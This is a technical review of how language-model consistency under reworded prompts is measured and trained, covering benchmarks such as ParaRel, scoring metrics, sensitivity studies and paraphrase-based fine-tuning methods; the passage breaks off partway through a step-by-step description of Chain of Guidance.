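# Training language models for semantic consistency: paraphrase data, consistent teachers and custom losses

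## What semantic consistency is and how it is measured

A language model is semantically consistent if it gives equivalent answers to inputs that mean the same thing. Models are often inconsistent. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tested BERT-large, which Google released in 2018, with fill-in-the-blank sentences about where the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw came from. The model correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in ___" with Amsterdam, but it completed "Adriaan Pauw is native to ___" with Madagascar.

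Current models contain far more factual knowledge than BERT did, but they too change some of their answers when a user rewords a question. As a result, two people who ask the same medical or legal question in different words may get conflicting advice. A test that uses only one wording of each question may also be a poor guide to how the model performs on other wordings. Several groups have therefore tried to train models to answer more consistently. Their results need careful interpretation because consistency can be measured in many ways, and a model can score well on some measures while getting worse.

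### What counts as the same answer

*Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition of consistency. Some researchers define the term to suit their own experiment, and others use it without defining it. The survey defines semantic consistency as f(X) = f(Y) if X and Y mean the same, where f(X) is the model's response to input X. This formula leaves out several things that people also call consistency or confuse with it.

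Semantic consistency does not require accuracy. BERT-large named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger under three different wordings, so it was consistent but wrong. Semantic consistency also excludes logical consistency, which concerns logically related inputs with different meanings. In the simplest case, negation, a model should complete "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" differently. A model that ignored the word "not" could do well on paraphrases but fail this test. Another case is transitivity, where a model that predicts that X implies Y and that Y implies Z should also predict that X implies Z.

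Agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt is a separate matter. Models usually pick each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked models the same multiple-choice questions repeatedly in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, and found that small models typically answered 50% to 85% of them consistently. Random sampling also adds noise to comparisons between two wordings. Most studies of paraphrasing avoid this by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely next word.

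"Mean the same" also has to be defined somewhat loosely. Elazar and colleagues use "quasi-paraphrases", which need not be strictly logically equivalent, and they count two answers as conflicting only if they cannot both be true. For example, a person's birthplace can be both a city and the country it lies in, but not two different cities. The test has to exclude questions with several right answers, such as which country borders Greece.

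Some tests of semantic consistency reword the question. Others keep the question and vary the prompt template, the fixed task wording that surrounds each question (such as "Choose the correct option" or "Answer with a letter only"). A third kind adds something to the prompt that should not change the answer, such as a hint of what the user hopes to hear, and compares the replies with and without the addition. A model that is consistent under one of these changes can be inconsistent under another.

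### Scoring short answers

When answers are short enough to compare exactly, the usual score is pairwise consistency. Take n wordings of one question, form every pair of answers, and count the pairs that match:

pairwise consistency = (number of matching pairs) ÷ (n(n − 1) / 2)

Suppose a model answers five wordings of a question with A, A, A, B and B. These answers form 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs. Three pairs match on A and one matches on B, so the score for the question is 4/10 = 0.4. The model's score is the average over all questions.

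Some studies instead report the share of answers that match the majority answer, which for the same five answers is 3 of 5, or 0.6. Both measures are called "consistency", so 60% in one paper can describe the same behaviour as 40% in another.

Neither score measures whether the answer is right. Consistent accuracy does, by counting a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly under every wording. This standard gets stricter as wordings are added. If a model had an independent 5% chance of failing on each wording, it would pass 77% of questions with five wordings and only 36% with twenty. Real errors are not independent, since models tend to fail hard questions under many wordings at once, but adding wordings still lowers the score. Figures for consistent accuracy are therefore comparable only between tests with similar numbers of paraphrases.

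The best-to-worst gap is the difference between a model's highest and lowest scores when it answers a whole test under each of several prompt templates. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 measurement by Cao and colleagues that found a gap of 45.48 points for Llama-2-70B-chat, whose worst prompt scored 9.38%. But the gap can be small even when the model is inconsistent on individual questions. If a model answers only questions one to five of a ten-question test correctly under one template, and only six to ten under another, both templates score 50% and the gap is zero, even though the model answered no question correctly under both.

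Consistency scores are also flawed, because a program that always gives the same reply scores perfectly. Training that rewards only agreement can push a model towards collapse, where it gives nearly the same answer to every question. Reporting accuracy alongside consistency exposes collapse when the questions have right answers.

Opinion questions have no correct answers, so researchers can't measure accuracy, but they can correct consistency scores for chance agreement. In *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) gave five models 200 opinion questions and five paraphrases of each, and allowed only Yes, No or Neither as answers. They used Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). A model that answers at random, with 90% Yes and 10% No, would agree with itself 82% of the time. If a model with the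 same split of answers had an observed agreement of 90%, its kappa would be 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. The three most consistent models matched their own majority answer about 90% of the time and had kappas between 0.64 and 0.67. GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 3 70B also had high raw consistency, but their kappas were about 0.31, which suggests that much of their agreement came from favouring one answer.

### The ParaRel benchmark

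The question about Adriaan Pauw comes from ParaRel, a benchmark that Elazar and colleagues built to measure consistency about facts. Much later work starts from its definitions. ParaRel covers 38 relations, such as "X was born in Y" or "X is the capital of Y", and each relation has between 2 and 20 sentence patterns that paraphrase one another, for a total of 328. The researchers took patterns from earlier collections and Wikipedia sentences, wrote more themselves, and had experts review the list. Graduate students then judged whether sampled pairs of patterns were paraphrases, and their answers agreed with the benchmark in 95.5% of cases.

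Each test inserts a known subject into every pattern of a relation and leaves the object blank. The model must pick the object from a closed list, such as a list of cities, which makes the task easier than free recall. The benchmark scores consistency on the 31 relations that have one right answer per subject.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Pairwise consistency (%) | Consistent accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
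| Always the commonest object | 23.1 | 100.0 | 23.1 |
| BERT-large | 48.1 | 61.1 | 29.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2 | 56.3 | 22.5 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7 | 52.1 | 23.8 |

The first row shows that consistency does not measure accuracy. A rule that names the most common object of each relation, whatever the subject, is 100% consistent but 23% accurate. Its consistent accuracy is slightly higher than that of RoBERTa-large, even though RoBERTa-large, when asked in the standard wording, gets nearly twice as many facts right as the rule does.

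The averages also hide large differences between relations. BERT-large was 92% consistent about capitals and 44% about who owns what. It was more consistent on facts that it could produce under at least one pattern (65.2%) than on facts that it never produced (48.1%), so some of the inconsistency comes from guessing. But it still contradicted itself on about a third of the pairs for facts it could produce, so ignorance does not explain all of it. These figures are for small, older models that fill in blanks, and they do not indicate how a current chatbot would do. The ParaRel paper's measures, including consistent accuracy, are still in use.

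### Scoring free-form answers

Exact matching stops working once a model answers in sentences, because it treats "He died in 1653" and "His death came in 1653" as different answers even though they mean the same thing. *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (Raj, Rosati and Majumdar, 2022) keeps the pairwise formula but replaces exact matching with a function that scores how closely two answers agree in meaning. The paper compares several candidates for that function.

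The simplest measures count shared words (ROUGE-1) or shared names of people and places. BERTScore compares a neural network's vectors for the words, so synonyms count as similar. A paraphrase classifier is trained on labelled sentence pairs to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. An entailment score comes from a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

To find out which of these people would recognise as consistency, Raj and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, with 3,962 paraphrases. Three volunteers labelled 903 pairs of answers to 100 of the questions as equivalent or not, and they agreed closely with one another. The answers came from OPT-2.7B, a small open model. The rank correlations of each score with the human labels (1 would mean a perfect match in ordering) were:

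| Agreement function | Correlation with human judgement |
|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.70 |
| BERTScore | 0.54 |
| Paraphrase classifier | 0.52 |
| Shared words (ROUGE-1) | 0.32 |
| Shared names | 0.15 |

Entailment does clearly best, and word overlap does poorly. BERTScore matches the paraphrase classifier here, but Raj and colleagues advise against it because it measures similarity, and similar answers can contradict each other, as "She was born in Paris" and "She was born in London" do. BERTScore also barely separated the models. With sampling off, the smallest model scored 90.7 and GPT-3, which is more than a thousand times larger, scored 92.3, while their entailment scores were 26.1 and 42.5.

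Even the strongest of these correlations leaves a lot of disagreement with human judgments, and the evidence comes from the answers of one small model from 2022. Any error in the agreement function carries over into the consistency score. The experiment also supports the warning about random sampling. OPT-2.7B scored 27.4 on entailment when it always chose the most likely word and 6.6 when it sampled.

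Consistency and accuracy were nearly unrelated in this experiment, whereas Elazar and colleagues found them strongly correlated in every model they examined. The choice of questions may explain the difference. On TruthfulQA, a model can repeat the same popular falsehood under every wording, and the larger OPT models tended to be more consistent but less truthful. On simple facts such as capitals and birthplaces, a model that has learned the answer will usually give it under any wording.

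### How sensitive current models are

Estimates of how consistent recent models are range from reassuring to alarming, and much of the difference comes from what each study varies and what it counts as consistent.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that language models are less sensitive to prompt wording than commonly thought. They ran seven models under 12 prompt templates and scored the results twice, first with conventional automatic rules and then with another language model that judged whether each answer was correct. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, Gemma-2's accuracy under conventional scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Most of the apparent sensitivity had come from scoring rules that missed correct answers in an unexpected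 form.

That result is a reason to be wary of old figures for the best-to-worst gap, but it concerns average scores under different templates and is weaker evidence about single questions. When human annotators checked a sample of the answers, 73% of questions had the same verdict under all 12 templates, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, only 52% did. Hua and colleagues interpret these figures as a sign of robustness, but the 73% figure also means that the verdict on about a quarter of the questions changed with the template.

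Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured both levels on 13 models in *Same Question, Different Answers*, rewording the questions themselves. Two automatic filters discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and human annotators judged 92% to 98% of a sample equivalent to the original. Average accuracy usually moved by no more than 5 points, but up to 47% of the paraphrase sets contained conflicting results. On TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 1.7B's answers to the original wordings were as accurate as its majority answers across paraphrases, but the two gave different results on 23% of the questions, with gains and losses cancelling out. Larger Qwen-3 models were more consistent, and letting them reason at length before answering also helped. GPT-4.1 scores 94% on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, but still had conflicting results on 15% of the paraphrase sets.

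Measured consistency is much lower when the rewording is more drastic. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) generated about 20 variations per problem, some of which changed the sentence structure or wrapped the problem in a story. Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, scored 93.4% on GSM8K in the original wording. It solved 99.2% of the problems under at least one wording but 38.2% under all of them. Part of that drop follows from the number of variations, for the reason given above. Part may come from faulty paraphrases, because some of the transformations remove content or add ambiguity on purpose, and only a language model checked that each variation kept its answer. The researchers did not compare these checks with human judgement. When other models did the writing, checking and grading, the average share of problems lost fell from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%.

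A similar doubt applies to the finding in *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) that synonyms lower scores more than changes of syntax do. Across 23 models, replacing words with synonyms lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 7.72 points on average, while rearranging the sentences lowered them by 1.64. But the synonym swaps also changed the answer options. In the paper's example, "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of Abraham Maslow's theory, became "Ladder of necessities", which might make even a student who knew the theory hesitate.

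Rewording a request can also change the format of the answer. In *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, Liu and Meng (2026) gave five compact models 150 requests and five variants of each. Many of the requests called for only a label or a single option, but the models often answered the variants in conversational prose instead. Only about 22% of the replies to closed-form variants contained the correct label as a whole word, and about 78% fell entirely outside the set of allowed answers. ("Collapse" here means losing the required format, not giving every question the same answer.) Some of those replies may have expressed the right answer in other words, the kind of miss that Hua and colleagues warn about, but that makes little difference to software that expects a single word.

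Rewording has a more systematic effect on yes-or-no questions. In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of rewording: synonyms, antonyms, phrases seeking agreement, and stronger versions of those phrases. Many models said "Yes" more often when the question included a phrase seeking agreement, and antonyms were particularly hard for them. The antonym test is close to a test of logical consistency, because replacing a word with its opposite normally reverses the correct answer. Some of these tendencies were already present after pretraining, and later training did not fully remove them.

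*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) asked 106 models to confirm a choice between two defensible options, such as a name for a cat. Adding "right?" to the question made older models agree somewhat more than a neutral question did, but in five of six model families the newer releases agreed less. Agreement fell by 32 points for Claude Fable 5 and by 28 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Replacing "right?" with "maybe?" raised agreement in nearly every model, old or new, by 27 points on average, and Fable 5 agreed with the tentative version 14 points more often than with the neutral question. The newer models therefore still respond to the user's tone, but in a different direction. The phrasing of the neutral question affected how much "right?" changed agreement, and even whether it raised or lowered it. In four open training pipelines, no model responded differently to "right?" and "maybe?" after pretraining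 alone, but all of them did by the end of post-training.

Most of the other measurements come from models well behind the current frontier, so their percentages are likely to overstate how often the best models of late 2026 contradict themselves. A steadier pattern than the percentages is that average scores change little while individual answers change considerably more.

### Training terms and the three families of methods

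The simplest way to change a model's behaviour is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further to reproduce given answers to given prompts. Many experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. In distillation, one model (the teacher) supplies answers or probabilities, and another (the student) learns to match them. Self-distillation uses the same model in both roles, usually with a different prompt for the teacher. Training is on-policy if the student learns from answers it samples itself as training proceeds, rather than from a fixed set made beforehand.

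Matching probabilities requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are. For distributions P and Q over the possible answers, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum, over all answers, of P × log(P / Q). It is zero when the two are identical. Suppose a model gives Yes a probability of 90% under one wording and 50% under another. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is 0.37 from the first to the second and 0.51 in the other direction, so the order matters. It is also infinite if an answer has zero probability under Q but not under P. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two and takes the mean of the two KL divergences, which here is 0.10. It avoids both problems because it is the same in both directions and never exceeds 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

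The three families of methods for training consistency differ mainly in where the target answer comes from. The first uses supervised fine-tuning on synthetic paraphrases, usually with a known correct answer attached to every wording, as *RoParQ* (2025) does for reworded questions. The second trains a student on the output of a teacher that already answers consistently, either another model or the same model with a better prompt, so it needs no correct answers from people. The third adds a custom loss or reward that penalises disagreement between equivalent inputs, as Elazar and colleagues did early on with a KL term computed in both directions. Because such a penalty can work without a target answer, a model can satisfy it by collapsing to the same answer for every input.

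## Training on synthetic paraphrases

The most direct way to make a model more consistent is to train it on several wordings of each question, all with the same correct answer. Most datasets contain only one wording of each question, so researchers have language models write the others. They discard rewordings that change the meaning, attach the original answer to the rest, and fine-tune a model on the result.

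The fine-tuning uses the ordinary loss, −log P(y | x), where P(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer y for the input x. The loss is zero when the model is certain of the correct answer, and it grows as that probability falls. Najafi and Fyshe (2024), in *RIFF*, add the average loss over M paraphrases of the input, called z₁ to z_M:

loss = −log P(y | x) − (1/M) × [log P(y | z₁) + … + log P(y | z_M)]

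Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 90% under the original wording, and 80% and 50% under two paraphrases. With natural logarithms, the original adds 0.11 to the loss, and the paraphrases add 0.46, the average of 0.22 and 0.69. The wording with the lowest probability for the correct answer adds the most, so training corrects it the most.

This formula makes the model more consistent only by training it towards the same answer for every wording, not by comparing its answers with one another. This training protects the model from collapse, which would produce a high loss. But the formula also treats every paraphrase as valid, so the method depends on the quality of the generated data.

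### Generating the paraphrases

Researchers usually generate paraphrases by prompting a large model. *RoParQ* takes multiple-choice questions from four existing tests and has two commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each write one paraphrase of each question. The prompt asks for different wording with exactly the same meaning and forbids any change to the answer options. It also includes the options and the correct answer so that the model can preserve the distinctions that matter. Simple rules first exclude questions that are hard to paraphrase safely, such as fill-in-the-blank items, questions longer than three sentences, and questions under ten words, where a small edit can easily change the meaning.

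A smaller, dedicated paraphraser is another option. Najafi and Fyshe started with a T5-base model that had learned to paraphrase from ChatGPT's rewordings, and trained it further with feedback from the text classifier it was meant to help. The paraphraser writes several candidates for each input, and the classifier gives each one a probability for the correct label. Training then shifts the paraphraser towards each candidate in proportion to that probability multiplied by the candidate's probability under the paraphraser. If the paraphraser were equally likely to write either of two candidates, and the classifier gave the correct label 80% for one and 20% for the other, the first would get four times the weight.

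Training the paraphraser with policy gradient, a standard reinforcement learning method, made its output degrade into nonsense, on which the classifier did no better than random guessing. RIFF avoids this by using the weighting just described and adding a KL penalty when the paraphraser moves far from its original behaviour.

The resulting paraphrases were closer in meaning to the original (the similarity score rose from 70.4 to 74.7 out of 100) and contained fewer invented details. They were also less varied. A score for how much their words differed from the original fell from 60.5 to 50.6. This is probably a drawback for consistency training, because the reward favours wordings that the classifier already handles well, and the classifier would learn more from wordings it gets wrong.

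### Filtering out changed meanings

A paraphrase classifier can do the first check automatically. It learns from sentence pairs labelled as equivalent or not, then estimates the probability that a new pair is equivalent. The researcher discards every paraphrase that scores below a set threshold. Raj and colleagues trained their classifier on PAWS, a dataset of pairs with scrambled words, and set the threshold at 0.8. Scrambling can produce pairs like "Did France beat Brazil?" and "Did Brazil beat France?", which share every word but differ in meaning, so a classifier that relied on word overlap would do badly.

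Raj and colleagues generated 8,956 paraphrases of the 817 TruthfulQA questions and kept 3,962 of them, or 44%. The rest were not necessarily faulty, because the researchers kept at most the six highest-scoring paraphrases of each question, which limited the total to 4,902. They then removed by hand the ones they did not consider real paraphrases.

The manual check did not raise the classifier's equivalence score, which was 93.3% for the unfiltered paraphrases and 92.4% for the final set. The human checkers and the classifier evidently disagreed about which paraphrases to reject, so a high automatic score is weak evidence that a set is clean. Raj and colleagues could check their test set by hand because it was small, but this is rarely practical for a large training set.

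Raising the filter's threshold removes more of the faulty paraphrases, but it can also remove the valid ones that differ most from the original wording, leaving near-copies from which the model learns little.

### When a paraphrase has a different answer

AmbigQA, a 2020 dataset of ambiguous questions, shows how small a change of meaning can be. One of its questions, when *The Simpsons* first aired, has two defensible answers. The family first appeared on 19 April 1987 in short cartoons on *The Tracey Ullman Show*, and the half-hour series began on 17 December 1989.

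When a language model rewords a training question, the correct answer can change, so copying the original answer can give the new question a wrong label. Suppose a training set contains the question "When did *The Simpsons* first air as a half-hour show?" with the answer 1989. A model might reword it as "When did *The Simpsons* first appear on television?" An automatic filter might well accept this as a paraphrase, but the correct answer is now 1987.

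Training on this pair teaches the model a wrong date. Many such pairs could also teach it to ignore details that determine the answer. A consistency score would not detect the problem, because a model that answered 1989 to both questions would count as consistent. If the test set had the same fault, the model's accuracy would also appear to improve. To find the error, someone has to check the answer to each paraphrase separately.

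The method therefore needs a correct answer for each original question and paraphrases that preserve that answer. If the filter works, nobody has to label the paraphrases one by one. The method does not apply directly to opinion questions or open-ended requests, which have no single correct answer to copy. For those, a model has to supply the target. Chain of Guidance does this by using a series of prompts to get more consistent answers.

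### Earlier results with small models

An older approach trains a model to recognise paraphrases as a separate task. *Accurate, yet inconsistent?* (Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz, 2021) introduced a consistency test called CALUM. The models' main task was to judge how two sentences relate, for example whether a premise implies a hypothesis. The researchers trained some models on this task alone and others on a mixture that included two existing datasets of sentence pairs for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. They then swapped the order of the premise and the hypothesis, keeping each labelled as premise or hypothesis, and checked whether the prediction changed.

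The additional training raised consistency by 13% on average, but the gains were uneven. RoBERTa-base improved from 66.4% to 86.5% on RTE, which has about 2,500 training examples, but only from 75.5% to 76.1% on QNLI, which has about 105,000. It is unclear whether the paraphrase data caused the gains, because every mixture included it and other sentence-pair tasks might have helped just as much. Swapping two sentences is also a much narrower change than rewording a question. Electra-small, one of the single-task models, collapsed on one dataset, where it was 100% consistent because it labelled every pair as equivalent.

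Najafi and Fyshe trained a RoBERTa-large classifier on 16 labelled examples per class, with and without eight paraphrases of each example. The benefit of the paraphrases depended on the tuning method. With soft-prompt tuning, which trains only a few vectors placed before the input, they raised average accuracy over six datasets from 76.1% to 78.3%. Tuning all of the model's weights gave 83.0% with or without paraphrases, and accuracy with LoRA fell from 82.6% to 82.3% when paraphrases were added.

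Najafi and Fyshe also tested the classifiers on reworded inputs. Those trained with paraphrases performed better, and soft-prompt tuning again gained the most. Averaging each classifier's predictions over the original input and its eight paraphrases raised LoRA's accuracy to 82.9%, but it requires nine predictions for every input.

### Varying the prompt template

Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *PAFT*, apply the same idea to prompt templates and leave the questions unchanged. In one of their examples, two templates that differ by a single word gave accuracies of 86% and 67% on the same dataset. PAFT, which stands for prompt-agnostic fine-tuning, works as follows:

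1. Ten language models write templates for the task, some with human-written examples to guide them and some without.
2. A random split sets aside 400 templates for training and 50 for testing.
3. At the start of each pass through the training data, the program picks one of the 400 templates at random.
4. It inserts a training example into the template and updates the model with the ordinary loss.
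5. After K updates it picks a new template. The default is K = 4, with three passes through the data.

With three passes, the model sees each question under at most three templates. It cannot memorise every combination of question and template, so it can do well on the combinations it has not seen only by learning to treat the templates alike.

Wei and colleagues used LoRA to train Llama 3 8B on five tests of reasoning and reading comprehension. They compared PAFT with fine-tuning on one fixed template, chosen by several methods, including an automatic search method called ZOPO. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the 50 unseen templates, both averaged over the five tests.

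| Training | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 61.2 | 8.4 |
| One template written by people | 81.9 | 4.8 |
| The template most accurate on the training set | 80.3 | 3.6 |
| One template chosen by ZOPO | 83.3 | 3.6 |
| PAFT, default settings | 87.5 | 1.3 |

PAFT was the most accurate method and the least sensitive to the template. Most of the benefit came from the first few templates, and in most cases about ten good ones worked nearly as well as the full pool. Accuracy stayed between 86.9% and 87.5% for values of K from 1 to 8, so the exact schedule mattered little here. This does not settle how best to group templates into batches.

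Two features of the experiment probably exaggerate PAFT's advantage. The test templates came from the same ten language models as the training templates, so the two sets may share habits of phrasing that real users' prompts would lack. The models trained with PAFT also wrote shorter replies, and their average test run took about one hour instead of more than four. The other models may have added unnecessary text when given unfamiliar templates. If so, the scoring program may have missed some of their correct answers, a problem Hua and colleagues found in other tests, and part of PAFT's advantage would come from replies that were easier to score.

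### Restating the question before answering

*RoParQ* trains the model to compare wordings as part of its reasoning. Each training example contains a question and a paraphrase of it. The model is instructed to restate the question in its own words, write a paraphrase that keeps the meaning, and check that it would choose the same option for that paraphrase. The training uses about 2,200 general knowledge questions and 5,000 mathematics questions.

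The paper measures consistency by taking a model's accuracy on each of three wordings of a question and calculating the standard deviation of the three. It averages this figure over all questions and reports the negative base-2 logarithm of the average, a score called XParaCon. Llama-3.1-8B's score on general knowledge rose from 2.186 to 2.629, so the average standard deviation fell from 22.0 to 16.2 percentage points. The next table converts all the scores to average standard deviations, for which lower is better.

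| Model, before → after | Knowledge: accuracy (%) | Knowledge: spread (points) | Maths: accuracy (%) | Maths: spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1 → 79.8 | 22.0 → 16.2 | 73.8 → 68.5 | 26.4 → 20.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.7 → 73.5 | 15.8 → 13.8 | 34.4 → 40.5 | 15.1 → 16.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.2 → 82.1 | 13.9 → 13.2 | 94.2 → 95.1 | 4.5 → 3.5 |

On general knowledge, all three models became more accurate and more consistent. On mathematics, Llama became more consistent but lost 5 points of accuracy, while Mistral became more accurate but slightly less consistent.

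Llama's large gain in consistency needs a further caveat, because *RoParQ* used Llama to choose the questions. Llama answered each of the three wordings with the options in eight different orders. A question entered the benchmark only if Llama answered correctly in all eight orders for one or two of the wordings, but not for all three. About a third of the candidates qualified (10,274 of 31,610). Almost any retraining is likely to make a model look better on questions chosen because it was inconsistent on them, much as students picked for one bad exam tend to do better on the next. Mistral and Qwen were not used to select the questions, and their gains on general knowledge were much smaller.

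The main results also compare each model only with its own untuned version, so they do not show how much of the improvement comes from restating and checking, and how much from additional training on similar questions.

### What fine-tuning on one wording does

Ordinary fine-tuning on a task, with no paraphrases in the training data, can by itself have a large effect on how sensitive a model is to the wording of an instruction. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, measured this sensitivity before and after fine-tuning models to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Each run trained a model with LoRA on 10,000 query-passage pairs under a single fixed instruction. Choi used two main training instructions, a short one and one that defined relevance in detail, and repeated each run with three random seeds.

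The test used ten other instructions, which GPT-5.5 drafted and Choi screened by hand. Choi had each model rank 100 passages per query and scored the top ten results with nDCG@10, which ranges from 0 to 1. Sensitivity is the standard deviation of that score across the ten instructions.

| Model | Sensitivity before | After, short instruction | After, detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
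| Qwen3 4B | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.019 |

In the two smaller models, sensitivity fell by between 54% and 71%. Scores improved most under the instructions that had worked worst. Training with the short instruction raised the 1.7B model's score from 0.20 to 0.48 under its worst test instruction, but only from 0.48 to 0.54 under its best.

The 8B model was already fairly stable, and neither training instruction changed its sensitivity by a statistically significant amount. The difference between the two instructions' effects was reliable, however, and a third instruction gave much the same result as the detailed one. Gemma-2-9B showed a difference in the same direction, but it was too small to be reliable, and Mistral-7B showed none. Plain fine-tuning therefore helped most where sensitivity was high to begin with. In a model that is already stable, its effect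 may depend on how the training instruction is worded.

In a second experiment by Choi, on product search, the measured effect of fine-tuning on sensitivity depended on the scoring method. When the 8B model wrote out its answers, sensitivity appeared to rise after fine-tuning, from 0.012 to 0.014 under one training instruction and 0.017 under another. When Choi instead compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two possible labels, sensitivity fell from 0.014 to 0.012 under the first instruction and stayed at 0.014 under the second. Badly formatted answers do not explain the difference, because more than 99.8% of the written answers were valid labels.

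Fine-tuning on a single template reduced the standard deviation from 8.4 points to between 3.5 and 4.8, and PAFT reduced it to 1.3. At least half of the total reduction therefore came from fine-tuning itself, and the rest came from the variety of templates. Any test of paraphrase training needs a comparison with single-template fine-tuning, especially if the model is small.

The wording of the training prompt can also affect how a model performs on other tasks. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training Prompt Matters*, fine-tuned models on one task and then on a second, using either the second task's original instruction or one of 20 paraphrases of it. They tested each model on both tasks and on a third that it had not trained on. The wording barely affected performance on the second task, but it had a large effect on how much the model forgot of the first task and how well it did on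 the third.

In one sequence of tasks, two training prompts that ask for nearly the same thing had opposite effects on Llama-2-7B. After training with "Create a concise summary based on the provided Amazon product review", the model scored 65% lower on the earlier task and 55% lower on the unseen task than it did after training with the original instruction. After training with the clumsier "Using Amazon's products reviews provided, create a Summary of the review", it scored 91% higher on the earlier task and 52% higher on the unseen one.

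These effects were partly predictable. Wordings that reduced forgetting also tended to help with unseen tasks, and the best sign of a good wording was a low loss before training, meaning that the model already gave the correct answers a relatively high probability. Shi and colleagues therefore generated 20 candidate wordings for each new task and trained with the one that had the lowest loss. This raised average performance over a sequence of tasks in every comparison, by 0.2 to 4.9 points. Choosing the highest-loss wording lowered average performance.

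The study does not measure consistency, because each model answered the second task under the same wording it was trained on. But it suggests that paraphrases in a training set can differ in their side effects even when they look interchangeable and produce the same accuracy on the task itself. Its remedy, training on the single most familiar wording, also conflicts with PAFT's. It gives up the variety that PAFT depends on, while a pool of varied templates will include some with a high loss.

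### Whether the training carries over to new formats

Kang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *When Format Changes Meaning*, studied changes even more superficial than rewording. They varied the spacing and capitalization around labels such as "Question:" but kept the wording of the question the same. Three formatting choices with two settings each gave eight formats. A question counted as inconsistent unless the model gave identical answers in all eight.

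People have little trouble with such changes. Three participants answered true-or-false questions in all eight formats. One was always consistent, one was inconsistent on 1.3% of the questions, and the third on 16%. The third was inconsistent even more often when the format stayed the same, which suggests lapses of attention. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-4o was inconsistent on 7% of the questions and Llama-3.1-8B on 10%.

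The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B separately on four tasks, with every training question in all eight formats. They tested the models on new questions in the same formats, with mixed results. When the prompt included a few solved examples, inconsistency on the common-sense test fell from 51% to 13%. Without the examples, it fell only from 10% to 9%. On the true-or-false questions, with examples in the prompt, inconsistency rose from 24% to 34%, although that model was trained on only 20 questions.

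A second test used the common-sense questions the model had trained on, but in 32 formats it had not seen. Accuracy rose from 76% to 92%, so the model had clearly learned many of the answers. But inconsistency also rose, from 18% to 21%. A change of spacing or capital letters could still change the answer on about a fifth of the questions.

Kang and colleagues trace the problem to the model's internal states. In the original Llama model, a simple classifier could identify a question's format from those states with more than 99% accuracy. The further apart two formats were in these states, the more often their answers conflicted, which suggests that format information affects the model's answers. The researchers therefore argue that training should target the internal states directly, and that adding more formats to the data is not enough.

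The evidence for that last step is limited, because the experiment covered only eight very similar formats and at most 263 training questions per task. PAFT used 400 varied templates, and its models became less sensitive to new ones. But PAFT compared average accuracy across templates, which can hide changes on individual questions, while Kang and colleagues counted a question as inconsistent if even one of its 32 answers differed. PAFT's results therefore do not rule out the failure that Kang and colleagues found.

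## Learning from a more consistent teacher model

Training on paraphrases requires one answer that fits every wording of a question. If a dataset has no such answer, a stronger teacher model can supply it. Strong models also contradict themselves, so the teacher's answers to separate paraphrases may conflict, and a student trained on conflicting answers would learn the inconsistency. The teacher therefore has to produce a single answer for each group of paraphrases before the student's training begins.

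*Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards* (2025) uses a vote to choose training targets. A large teacher model answers each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the target. If no answer gets enough votes, the question goes into a separate set of failures. In *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025) instead show the teacher a list of candidate answers and ask it to choose one. Their experiments are the most direct test so far of whether a weaker model can learn consistency from a stronger one.

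### Chain of Guidance step by step

Take the question "When is the Earth closest to the Sun?", which has the answer early January. With GPT-4 as the teacher, Chain of Guidance would handle it like this:

1. **Paraphrase the question.** A prompt describes four techniques, with an example of each: using synonyms, changing word forms, changing the sentence structure and changing conjunctions. The model writes one paraphrase with each technique, such as "At what point is the Earth nearest to the Sun?"
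2. **Answer each paraphrase.** The teacher answers the four paraphrases separately. Suppose three answers name early January and one names early July, when the Earth is in fact farthest from the Sun.
3. **Shorten the answers.** Another prompt reduces each answer to a few words, such as "Early January" or "Early July".
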